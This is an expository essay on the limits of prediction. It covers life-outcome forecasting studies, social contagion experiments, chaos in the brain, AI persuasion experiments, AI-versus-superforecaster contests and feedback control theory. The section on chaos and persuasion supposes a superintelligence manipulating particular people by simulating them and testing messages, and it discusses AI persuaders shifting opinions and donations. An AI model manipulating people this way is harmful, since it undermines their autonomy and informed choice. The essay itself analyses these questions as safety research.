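*R*² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predicting the average for every family. For yes-or-no outcomes, the squared error is the Brier score, so *R*² measures how much a forecaster improves on always stating the base rate. The forecaster in the earlier example, who sorted 1,000 cases into two groups, scored 0.0675, while the base rate alone would have scored 0.09. His *R*² is 1 − 0.0675/0.09 = 0.25. No team in the contest reached 0.25 on any outcome.

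| Outcome at age 15 | Best *R*² |
|---|---|
| Child's average school grade | About 0.2 |
| Household's material hardship | About 0.2 |
| Child's perseverance, or "grit" | About 0.05 |
| Household's eviction | About 0.05 |
| Main caregiver losing a job | About 0.05 |
| Main caregiver taking part in job training | About 0.05 |

An *R*² of 0.2 reduces the typical error by only about 11%, because √0.8 ≈ 0.89, and an *R*² of 0.05 reduces it by 2.5%. The best entries were only somewhat better than a simple regression with four predictors. Three of these described the mother when the child was born (her race or ethnicity, marital status and education), and the fourth was the same outcome, or a similar one, at age nine.

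The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were much closer to each other than to the actual outcomes. For some families, every team's predictions were far off. For eviction, job loss and job training, the errors were large for the families where the event happened and small for the rest. Forecasts of rare disasters also have large errors when the disaster happens.

Those six outcomes might have been unusually hard to predict, so Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, tried 484 outcomes from the same study, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median *R*² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. The models predicted a few outcomes much better, including whether the caregiver was married to the child's other biological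 parent (*R*² of 0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). These tend to change slowly or, like height, follow a familiar pattern.

Even then, complicated models added very little. Their median gain over a regression on the single best predictor was 0.01. The gain for height was larger, at 0.29 over a regression on the child's sex alone, but Cantrell and colleagues found that a regression on sex and height percentile at age nine did about as well as the winning model. Coarse-graining helped slightly. Scales that combine several survey answers had a median *R*² of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for other outcomes, probably because some of the noise in the separate answers cancels out.

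### How much of the error more data could remove

A low score doesn't tell us whether the models were poor or whether the data lacked the answer. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, separate these possibilities. Let *X* be everything the survey recorded about a child up to age nine, *Y* the child's grades at 15 and *f*(*X*) the model's prediction. Then

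Expected squared error = E[Var(*Y* | *X*)] + E[(*f*(*X*) − E[*Y* | *X*])²]

The first term is the *irreducible error*. Children with identical survey records still get different grades, and no model using only those records can predict the difference. The second term is the *learning error*, the gap between the model's prediction and the true average for children with that record. Data on more families would reduce only the learning error. More variables would reduce the irreducible error but could increase the learning error, because the model would have more to learn from the same number of families.

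The contestants had training data on only 2,121 children, which made it very hard to learn from 12,942 variables. Even if an expert cut the variables to 1,000 and considered only their separate effects and their effects in pairs, a model would have to estimate 500,500 quantities.

Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out where the irreducible error came from. They chose many whose children had done much better or worse than the winning model predicted. Some children's lives had changed after the survey at age nine. A girl they call Bella struggled at school after her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. Charles, who attended school online, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4 but reported 1.75. During the term those grades covered, he had been studying in the basement, where he often played video games. His mother later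 stopped this, and his grades recovered.

In other cases the survey data were missing something or too crude. An elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning while her mother was involved in illegal activities, but no variable recorded this help. Hennessey described her relationship with her mother as "not very close", the lowest answer available. The two physically fought, and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. Hennessey's average was 1.25, against a prediction of 2.71.

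"Irreducible" here means irreducible only for predictors limited to this list of variables. A superintelligence could learn about Lola's neighbour by asking a few more questions. It could not have foreseen Charles's term in the basement when he was nine, but it could have updated its forecast when the term began. Depending on how Bella's father died, medical records might have shown a higher risk, or nothing. Lundberg and colleagues did not measure the relative size of the two error terms. The best model for grades had an *R*² of 0.19, and nobody knows how much of the remaining 81% of the variation a better-informed predictor could explain.

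### National registers and newer models

Denmark's government registers contain far more cases than any survey. In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) used them to build life2vec, a model with the same kind of architecture as a language model. They turned each person's jobs, income, addresses and hospital diagnoses from 2008 to 2015 into a sequence of artificial words. They trained the model first to fill in missing words, then to predict which of about 2.3 million people no older than 55 would die in the next four years.

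Savcisens and colleagues used the correlation between predicted and actual deaths, rather than how often the model was right, because few people of that age die. The correlation is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guesses, and they corrected it for people whose fate was unknown, such as emigrants. Life2vec scored 0.41, 11% better than the other models they tried.

They present this as evidence that accurate predictions about individuals are possible with detailed enough data, in contrast to the Challenge. But the two results may be closer than this contrast suggests. For ordinary yes-or-no data, the square of this correlation is the share of the variation that the predictions can explain. Here that is 0.41² ≈ 0.17, slightly less than the best score for grades in the Challenge. The comparison is rough, partly because a yes-or-no prediction discards some of the information in the model's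 probabilities. Savcisens and colleagues also examined five people who had died although the model placed them among those most likely to survive. Two had died in accidents, two of cancer and one of a heart attack.

Other recent models use different data or an easier task. *LifeSentence* (2026) describes a language model that reads a person's history up to a random point and predicts the next life event. It got both the type of event and the person's age right 35.3% of the time, more than twice as often as the next-best model. Its accuracy fell between the ages of 20 and 30, when a lot tends to happen. *Large language models predict cognition and education* found that essays written by people born in Britain in 1958 predicted their cognition and education about as well as genetic data or expert assessments, or better. So data that earlier forecasters didn't use may contain useful information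 about a person's future.

### Why the scores are hard to compare

A forecast of someone's next life event may reach only a few months ahead, while the Challenge asked about events six years after its last survey. The populations also differed, because life2vec included only Danes with at least 12 income records in 2015, which left out many people with irregular lives. A model trained on millions of people also has less learning error than one trained on 2,121, even if both groups are equally predictable.

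Smaller samples sometimes give better predictions than larger ones. Cantrell and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison in which a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than a large register, mainly because the survey had asked people whether they intended to have children.

Even within the Challenge, the same *R*² can mean different things for different outcomes. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that 21% of caregivers in the training data had lost a job but only 6% of families had been evicted, which makes *R*² hard to compare between the two.

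A forecast can also have a low *R*² and still be useful. Suppose 60 of 1,000 families will be evicted, and a forecaster picks 100 families, 20 of whom will be evicted. The risk is 20% in that group and about 4.4% in the rest. Her *R*² is only about 0.04, yet a charity that can help 100 families would reach 20 of those facing eviction if it used her list, and about six if it chose at random. If the charity had to reach all 60, the forecast would be nearly useless, because her list misses 40 of them.

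### Songs in parallel worlds

Surveys record each life only once, so they can't show whether a different outcome was possible from the same start. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment, known as Music Lab, that ran the same small social process several times. Visitors to their website could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by little-known bands. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The site assigned the others at random to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero. Across two versions of the experiment, 14,341 people took part.

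Different songs became hits in different worlds. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown", which ranked 26th among people who couldn't see the download counts, but first in one world and 40th in another. The songs most popular with people who couldn't see the counts seldom did badly in the worlds, and the least popular seldom did well, but a song in between could end up almost anywhere. When the site listed the songs in order of downloads, which made other people's choices more visible, success became more unequal and less predictable.

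A forecaster who knew only the songs and the general tastes of the audience could not have named the winner in every world, because that information was the same for all of them. But different people arrived in each world, and in a different order, so the experiment doesn't show that a predictor with full knowledge of every visitor would have failed. It also doesn't rule out accurate forecasts made after the first downloads. *Predictive Analysis for Social Processes I* (2009) uses cultural markets to argue that accurate prediction, if possible at all, has to consider how people influence one another as well as the qualities of what they are choosing.

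A market that is hard to predict can still be influenced. In a 2008 follow-up, Salganik and Watts reversed the download counts partway through, so that unpopular songs appeared popular. Most of these false rankings became partly true as later visitors followed them, although the very best songs recovered in the long run.

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (*Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, 2016) tried to estimate how much of this uncertainty would remain with better data. They divided prediction error into a part that comes from inadequate data or models and a part that is inherent in the social system. They studied *cascades* on Twitter, in which people pass on a post to their followers, who may pass it on again. Their best models used extensive information about the users and their past posts, but explained less than half of the variation in the size of cascades.

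They then simulated cascades on an artificial network similar to Twitter, where they knew everything about the process except the outcome of each person's random choice to share or not. Forecasts could be considerably better when they knew exactly how appealing each post was and the posts were all much alike. Small errors in judging the appeal, or small differences between posts, greatly reduced the best possible accuracy. Martin and colleagues concluded that the realistic limit was not far from the accuracy they had already achieved, and was probably lower for other social systems where data are harder to get.

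That ceiling assumes that each decision to share is random, like a coin toss. A superintelligence that could read signs of what each person was about to do could partly predict those decisions, so its ceiling would be higher. The simulation's limit therefore applies to a predictor that knows only how likely each person is to share. Whether any predictor could know more than that depends partly on what happens inside the brain.

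### Chaos in the brain

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) argues that chaos makes some human behaviour unpredictable, just as it makes the path of a pinball unpredictable. Single neurons, small networks of neurons and the networks in sense organs can all behave chaotically. When they do, small differences typically grow so fast that a simulation stops matching the original in less than a second. Even the most accurate copy of a brain that physics allows would then soon behave differently from the original.

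A superintelligence might try to manipulate someone by simulating them, testing thousands of messages on the simulation and sending the real person the one that worked best. AI Impacts suggests that this would fail if nobody can emulate a particular brain, and that images or phrases designed to trigger an exact response would also be less likely to work.

Heninger and Johnson had good reasons to hedge this conclusion. Neurons behave chaotically only in some circumstances, and nobody knows whether the brain as a whole amplifies atomic differences until they change what a person does. Recordings of whole-brain activity are unpredictable, but it is hard to tell whether this is due to chaos or noise, except in unusual cases such as epileptic seizures. AI Impacts admits that the argument can seem to rule out the predictions people make about each other every day. It suggests that the parts of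 the brain that matter for a given behaviour may not be chaotic, or that the chaos may have steady statistics. It also suggests that people may predict each other fairly well because they do so with the same kind of brain.

You can predict that a friend who always orders coffee will order it again without knowing which of her neurons will fire. AI Impacts compares the brain to the atmosphere in this respect and suggests that rules of thumb might predict a person better than a simulation of every neuron. It thinks the limit on how far people can be persuaded may be fairly low. It proposes checking this against the most effective brainwashing that people have managed, but had not yet done so.

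### Persuading people without predicting them

A more direct test is whether an AI system can change people's minds without a detailed model of their brains. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated it again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. A control group discussed a non-political topic with an AI system.

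The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved people's ratings, minus the change in the control group.

| Human persuaders | Average effect, in points | AI's additional effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
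| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching on the AI's methods | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

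The AI did this by using the same general strategy with everyone, as Hackenburg and colleagues had instructed, not by working out how each brain would respond. In the policy experiments, that strategy was to provide a lot of information. Like the human persuaders, the AI could adapt to people's replies. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the different groups of persuaders, the average number of checkable factual claims in a conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect, though this correlation doesn't prove that the claims caused the variation.

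This is strong evidence that people can be hard to predict without being hard to influence, at least for average opinions. It also fits a guess by AI Impacts that emulating people is not the best way to persuade them. The commercial models in the experiments are far from superintelligent, so we can't tell from their results how high the limit is.

A persuader can shift an average without predicting how any one person will react. Suppose a conversation raises ratings by 13 points on average, but individual reactions vary unpredictably around this with a standard deviation of 25 points. A forecast for one person will often be wrong by 25 points. But if 1,000 people react independently, the standard deviation of their average is 25/√1,000 ≈ 0.8 points. The persuader can be almost certain that the average will rise by between 11 and 15 points.

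If people influence each other, their unpredictable reactions no longer fully cancel out. If each person's reaction has a standard deviation of 25 points and any two people's reactions have a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the average cannot fall below √0.1 × 25 ≈ 7.9 points, however many people the persuader reaches. Music Lab's worlds differed because listeners influenced each other, so thousands could follow the same early lead. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments talked to their partners one at a time, so the experiments could not show what would happen if the same people then argued about the policies with each other.

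The effects also faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In a follow-up to the fourth experiment, the researchers could no longer detect an effect on donations. Repeated conversations might keep the effect alive, but nobody has tested this.

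Heninger and Johnson were mainly concerned with precise, long-term control over a particular person, and these experiments do not show that an AI system can achieve it. An agent trying to win a referendum needs only enough people to change their minds by voting day, but averaging over thousands of people won't help an agent whose plan depends on what one official will decide next year.

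## Forecasting contests between people and AI systems

In a forecasting contest, entrants give probabilities for future events, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. Every question needs precise rules for settling it. In early 2026, for example, the forecasting platform Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would file a registration statement for a stock-market listing before 15 March. "Will OpenAI go public soon?" would have been a bad question, because entrants could have disagreed about the answer. Organisers also can't wait long for answers, so most questions close within weeks or months.

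Because a raw Brier score depends on how hard the questions were, contests usually compare entrants with one another, with a market or with a crowd. These comparisons show who forecasts better, but not how close the winner came to the best possible forecast.

### From Tetlock's experts to superforecasters

Starting in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting some 82,000 forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that on average the experts did little better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue.

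People did much better in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers recruited thousands of volunteers for their entry, the Good Judgment Project. Each year they named the top 2% *superforecasters* and had them work in small teams. Most superforecasters stayed near the top in later years, so luck alone can't explain their scores.

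### AI systems on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Each round has 500 yes-or-no questions. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and a program generates the rest from data series such as share prices and interest rates. The superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024 and haven't taken part since. AI systems have answered different questions in later rounds, so the institute adjusts all scores for question difficulty.

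*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) still ranked superforecasters first, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081. Early in 2026 they led the best AI system by 0.017, about a year's progress at the rate AI systems were then improving. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the institute projected that AI would catch up in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027.

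In July 2026, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI systems were probably as accurate as superforecasters on that benchmark. The top system, from the start-up Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several language models. If this system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap like the observed one 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was between 14% and 16%. None of these gaps is statistically significant, but the scores are uncertain enough that real differences could still exist.

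Cassi's system also became the first to rank above the superforecasters on questions from markets and forecasting platforms, which often concern one-off events. On 11 August it led by 76.6 to 75.6 on the Brier Index. The index converts a Brier score into 100 × (1 − √score), so always saying 50% earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. In April the superforecasters had led the best AI system by 80.3 to 75.8. Their score then fell by 4.7 points, although their forecasts were two years old and hadn't changed. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), explains that scores on the index fall when the pool of questions becomes harder.

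Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute was comparing improving AI systems with forecasts from 2024 by people who had worked mostly alone and seldom updated their predictions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute also acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time and plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026.

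### Copying the market

Entrants on ForecastBench can see the market price for each market question, which is already a good forecast. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* quotes the institute's own finding that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its instructions. The model repeated the price on 26 of 122 questions.

Dominus compared 527 entries with the market and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market price, while none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. The comparison was slightly unfair to the entrants because it used the price on the day their forecasts were due, and the price they saw was ten days older. Dominus estimates that copying the older price would have scored 70.9 on the Brier Index. Cassi's system and the superforecasters both scored several points more, so they probably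 improved on the market's forecast.

Most systems don't improve on the market price. The models that ForecastBench runs itself, which lack the research tools of the leading entries, scored 51.5 when they couldn't see the price, barely better than always answering 50%. When they could see it, they scored 68.1, which is lower than they would have scored by copying it exactly.

### The Metaculus series and the Metaculus Cup

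Metaculus has professional forecasters, whom it calls Pros, answer some of the same questions as the bots in the same season. The bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. In the spring 2026 series, which ran from 7 January to 15 April, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and ten Pros answered 99 of them. Metaculus combined the forecasts of the ten best bots and compared them with the combined forecasts of the Pros. For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

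100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / Pros' probability for what happened)

A score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome only about 82% of the probability that the Pros gave it, since e<sup>−0.2</sup> ≈ 0.82. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives the averages for five seasons:

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
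| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

The bots showed no clear progress for a year, then almost caught up with the Pros. In the spring, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin. Individually, nine of the ten Pros still beat every bot. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI systems might not pass the Pros until mid-2027.

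An AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots, for the first time on 5 September 2026. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems also came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. The best AI system in the spring Cup had come third, behind two people. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

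A Cup has only about fifty questions, as Scott Alexander notes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), so luck has a large effect on the ranking. In the spring series, which had 99 questions, the leading individuals' average scores had a margin of error of about 6 points or more, and first and tenth place were less than 5 points apart. The margins would be wider with half as many questions. The human entrants in the Cup also weren't necessarily the best in the world. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares such results to exhibition matches, though its author, who works with the forecasting start-up Preseen, thinks AI forecasters are now close to human performance.

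### Tests on questions from the past

Waiting for answers is slow, so developers often test their systems on questions whose answers are already available. Those answers can leak, because a model may have learned the outcome in training or its search tool may return a page edited after the event. In *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus distrusts claims based on such tests that AI systems match superforecasters.

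The *Financial Times* tried to prevent such leaks when it tested an AI system on past interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve. The system did as well as the market but no better. Good Judgment argues that this was because the system relied heavily on market prices, as its explanations showed. The company also says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions.

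### Whether more skill lengthens the horizon

According to the Hindustan Times, a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Both groups were less accurate the further ahead they forecast.

The algebra of the Brier score suggests how. Even a forecaster who always states the true chance *c* can't expect to score below *c*(1 − *c*). If her forecasts are too high by *b* on average and also vary at random with variance σ², her expected score becomes

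*b*² + σ² + *c*(1 − *c*)

These terms are her bias, her noise and the information she lacks. If the facts support a chance of 30%, and her forecasts average 40% with a standard deviation of 15 points, bias adds 0.01 and noise adds 0.0225 to a minimum of 0.21. Averaging ten such forecasters with independent noise cuts the noise term to 0.00225 and leaves the others unchanged. Only new information can reduce the 0.21. For example, if one more fact would move the chance to either 10% or 50%, with equal probability, learning it would lower the last term to 0.17 on average.

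In 2021 Ville Satopää, Tetlock, Mellers and a colleague used a related model to analyse forecasts from the 2011–2015 tournament. Training, teamwork and the selection of talented people had each improved the forecasts, partly by reducing noise. AI developers can easily reduce noise by running a system several times and averaging the results.

Less noise also lengthens the horizon, though the added range eventually has little value. A forecaster without bias beats the base rate only while σ² is smaller than the variance of *c* across cases, which measures how well today's facts separate likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose this variance starts at 0.09 and halves with every 100 days of lead time. With noise of 0.0225, she beats the base rate up to 200 days ahead, and with a tenth of that noise, up to about 530 days. Each further tenfold cut would add about 330 days, much as better measurements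 add a fixed number of predictable bounces in pinball. But beyond 530 days, even a forecast with no noise would improve on the base rate's Brier score by no more than about 0.002.

To forecast usefully further ahead than this, an agent needs facts that stay informative for longer. AI systems can look for them in far more places than a person can. *Tetlock Among the Machines* describes how Preseen's system, for one question, read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's files. Whether any facts stay informative for decades probably depends on the subject. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997, some reaching 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster on topics where specialists had no advantage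 in short-range forecasts.

*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) points out that people who practise on short-range questions learn to expect slow change, which may make them worse at long-range ones. Metaculus builds the same expectation into its own bots by telling them, in their standard instructions, to put extra weight on the status quo. That advice is sensible for a question about the next three months but may be badly wrong for one about the next thirty years.

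According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. Some experts think this is a single error that affects many related questions, so it may not recur. Others suspect that historical base rates are a poor starting point in a field that changes this fast.

### Barak, Edelman and Sotala on the value of intelligence

In 2022 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that greater intelligence gives less of an advantage as goals become more distant. A more intelligent agent can make better use of detailed predictions, which are possible for short-term goals. For long-term goals, they claimed, even the best agent has to rely on rules of thumb, which take less skill to use well. A superintelligence running a company might then have no advantage over a human chief executive who uses AI advisers for short-term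 tasks.

Barak and Edelman supported their argument with Swedish data on cognitive ability. Doctors, lawyers, judges, economists and political scientists scored higher than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They took this to mean that intelligence matters more in jobs with short time horizons.

AI Impacts thinks the argument is partly right. Time alone is a poor measure of difficulty, because some systems are far more chaotic or complex than others. Finding good rules of thumb and knowing when to use them is also hard, so the best possible performance may still take great skill. On this view, each further gain in intelligence brings less benefit than the last. The Swedish data may also have another explanation, which is that if chief executives need both charisma and intelligence, and few people have a great deal of both, companies may accept somewhat less intelligence to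 get more charisma.

The data also compare people only with other people, so they don't show how an agent far outside the human range would perform. Barak and Edelman are right about the extreme case, because nobody can beat the base rate once today's facts no longer distinguish one future from another. But the Swedish scores don't show how far into the future that happens. AI Impacts doubts Barak and Edelman's conclusion that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, since people are bad at predicting many things that don't seem inherently unpredictable.

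Kaj Sotala makes a similar point in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* He accepts that longer forecasts often need exponentially more measurements, but replies that limits to prediction don't imply that humans are close to them. His evidence includes a list by the psychologist James Shanteau of occupations in which experts perform well, such as weather forecasting, chess and livestock judging, and those in which they perform badly, such as stockbroking, parole supervision and intelligence analysis. Shanteau attributed much of the difference to feedback. Weather forecasters, for example, repeat the same kind of task and soon find out whether they were right.

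People may forecast some fairly predictable events badly because they rarely learn from their mistakes. An AI system can get much more practice, because its developers can wipe its memory and run it on the same past question as often as they like, provided they keep the answer from leaking to it. This helps much less with forecasts over decades, because few old questions of that kind have recorded answers.

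We can't yet tell from the contests which of the two views is right. AI systems now forecast roughly as well as the best people, which we would expect if the best people were already near the limit of possible accuracy, but also if the systems were going to keep improving past that level. If the systems improve for several more years and become clearly better than the best people, that would be good evidence that Sotala is right about questions about events a few months ahead.

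### What contests cannot show

An agent choosing between actions needs to know what would follow from each, but most contests test only forecasts of what will happen. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. If a weak economy helps the opposition win an election and then continues, a forecaster can rightly expect a weak economy after an opposition win, even though the win didn't cause it. The institute is studying this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can reload from a saved position and replay with a single change, which is impossible in the real world.

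No AI system has a forecasting track record spanning decades either. Alexander asked one commercial system whether the rate of colds and other respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040, and after about five minutes it gave a 7% chance. Its reasons were sensible, but nobody can score the forecast until 2040, and by then the company will have replaced the system many times. Researchers could remove all knowledge of recent events from a model and ask it to forecast them, but it is difficult to remove every clue.

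Forecasts of rare catastrophes are even harder to test, because none may occur even during a long contest. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament about threats to humanity. By the middle of 2025, 38 of its short-term questions had answers, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate. That result gives no reason to prefer either group's estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100, which was 1% for the median superforecaster and 6% for the median expert.

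Finally, contests score forecasters only on questions that somebody thought to ask, so forecasters lose no points for missing a danger that neither the organisers nor the entrants imagined. Good Judgment found that AI systems wrote poor questions in its trials, with ambiguous rules or references to data that didn't exist. But the co-founder of Mantic, a British forecasting start-up, told The Straits Times that the most advanced systems can now formulate their own questions (*Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*).

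## How much prediction it takes to reach a goal

To judge whether her forecasts are good enough, the engineer in the town behind the flood wall has to know what the town wants to prevent and what she can do about it, and a Brier score measures neither. Suppose the river would top the wall in 4% of years if she did nothing, but she can always stop it by opening a sluice gate twelve hours beforehand. The town will accept a 1% chance of a flood each year. If her forecasts give twelve hours' warning of 80% of these rises, the chance of a flood is 4% × 20% = 0.8% a year, which is within the town's limit. If they give warning of only 70%, the chance is 1.2%, which is above it.

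This test for sufficient prediction applies to one goal, one period and one limit, and the same forecasts can pass one version of it and fail another. If the years are independent, a 0.8% chance of a flood each year gives a 33% chance of at least one in fifty years, so the engineer would fail badly if the town's 1% limit covered all fifty. If the town raised the wall until the river topped it in only 0.5% of years, she would meet the annual limit without any forecasts. If the gate worked in two hours, she could wait for a later and more accurate forecast. The goal also has to include everything the town cares about. She could prevent every flood by leaving the gate open all year, but that would empty the reservoir, so if the town also wants drinking water, false alarms count against her too.

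The standard for Dakara's guardian angel is different. It only has to miss fewer dangers than people would. A superintelligence could meet that standard and still leave a 5% chance of a disaster when people would accept no more than a 1% chance of it.

### A better forecast that changes nothing

Decision theorists define the *value of information* as how much the information improves the expected result of a decision. A shopkeeper in the same town can move her stock upstairs for £5,000. If she doesn't, a flood would destroy £100,000 worth of it. She should move it whenever the chance of a flood is above 5%. Today's forecast is 30%, so she moves it.

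One forecasting service would change her forecast from 30% to either 20% or 40%, with equal probability. This would improve her expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.20, but she would move the stock in both cases, so the service is worth nothing to her. A rival service would give her a forecast of about 33% nine times out of ten and 2% the other time. It would improve her expected score slightly less, to 0.201. But when the forecast is 2%, she can leave the stock where it is, which saves £5,000 at an expected cost of £2,000. The rival's forecasts are therefore worth £300 to her on average.

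With perfect forecasts, she would pay the £5,000 only on the 30% of occasions when a flood was coming, or £1,500 on average. Perfect forecasts are therefore worth an average of £3,500 to her each time, and no predictor could be worth more, however intelligent. A superintelligence might help her more by inventing a cheaper way to protect the stock.

### Strength in place of foresight

An architect can't forecast next month's wind, but she can design a building that will stand through it. She needs to know how often very strong winds occur, not when. If the building would fall only in a wind so strong that it comes once in 1,000 years on average, the chance of such a wind in fifty years is about 5%. If she designs for the wind that comes once in 10,000 years, the chance falls to 0.5%. An accurate forecast for next month wouldn't change her design, although the crew would want a forecast for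 the day they lift the roof into place.

Designing a building to withstand a range of wind forces works only if the engineer knows that range well enough. Wind records cover a century or two at most, so she has to extrapolate to estimate the strongest wind expected once in 10,000 years on average, and a changing climate makes the old records less reliable. Unlike wind, an attacker would also look for the weakest part of the building.

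She can also overlook a way for the building to fail. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State made it strong enough to withstand the steady push of very fast winds. In November 1940, four months after it opened, a wind of only about 64 km/h set the deck twisting until it broke. The designers needed to foresee that wind could make the deck twist, but not the date when it would happen.

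### Correcting errors along the way

Feedback control, which means measuring the result of each action and correcting the next one, can greatly reduce how far ahead an agent has to predict. For example, an agent might have to keep an object within 10 cm of a line for 1,000 steps, when the object's distance from the line grows fivefold at every step, much as errors grow in pinball. The agent can measure the object's position to within 1 mm.

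An agent that measured only once would be wrong by up to 5 mm after one step, 25 mm after two and 125 mm after three, which is already too much. To plan all 1,000 steps in advance, it would need to know the starting position to about 700 decimal places. But if it measures the object at every step and corrects its position in time for the next, it only needs to forecast one step ahead, and the error never exceeds 5 mm, provided that nothing else disturbs the object.

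Delay makes this harder. If each correction takes effect two steps after the measurement it is based on, the error can reach 25 mm, and the agent fails if the delay is three steps. How far ahead the agent must predict therefore depends on the time between measuring and correcting, and hardly at all on how long the task lasts.

The agent must also be able to push hard enough. If its strongest push moves the object 40 mm, it can bring the object back from 9 mm away, since that distance grows to 45 mm and the push reduces it to 5 mm. From 11 mm away, the distance grows to 55 mm and the push reduces it only to 15 mm, which is farther than before, so the object escapes whatever the agent does.

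### The data-rate theorem

Control theorists have worked out how much information feedback needs. In a linear system with one unstable direction, the state at the next step is

*x*ₙ₊₁ = *a xₙ* + *zₙ* − *uₙ*

where *a* is the growth factor, *zₙ* is an outside disturbance and *uₙ* is the correction. Suppose the controller knows only that *x* lies somewhere in an interval. After one step the interval is *a* times as wide. A message that can take *M* different values can tell the controller which of *M* equal parts contains *x*, so the interval stops growing only if *M* is at least *a*. A system may also have several directions, each with its own growth factor λ. The *data-rate theorem* gives the number of bits *R* that the controller must receive at each step:

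*R* > Σ log₂ |λ|

The sum covers only the directions in which errors grow. If errors grow fivefold per step in one direction, more than log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits per step are needed. A second direction in which errors double would add one bit per step.

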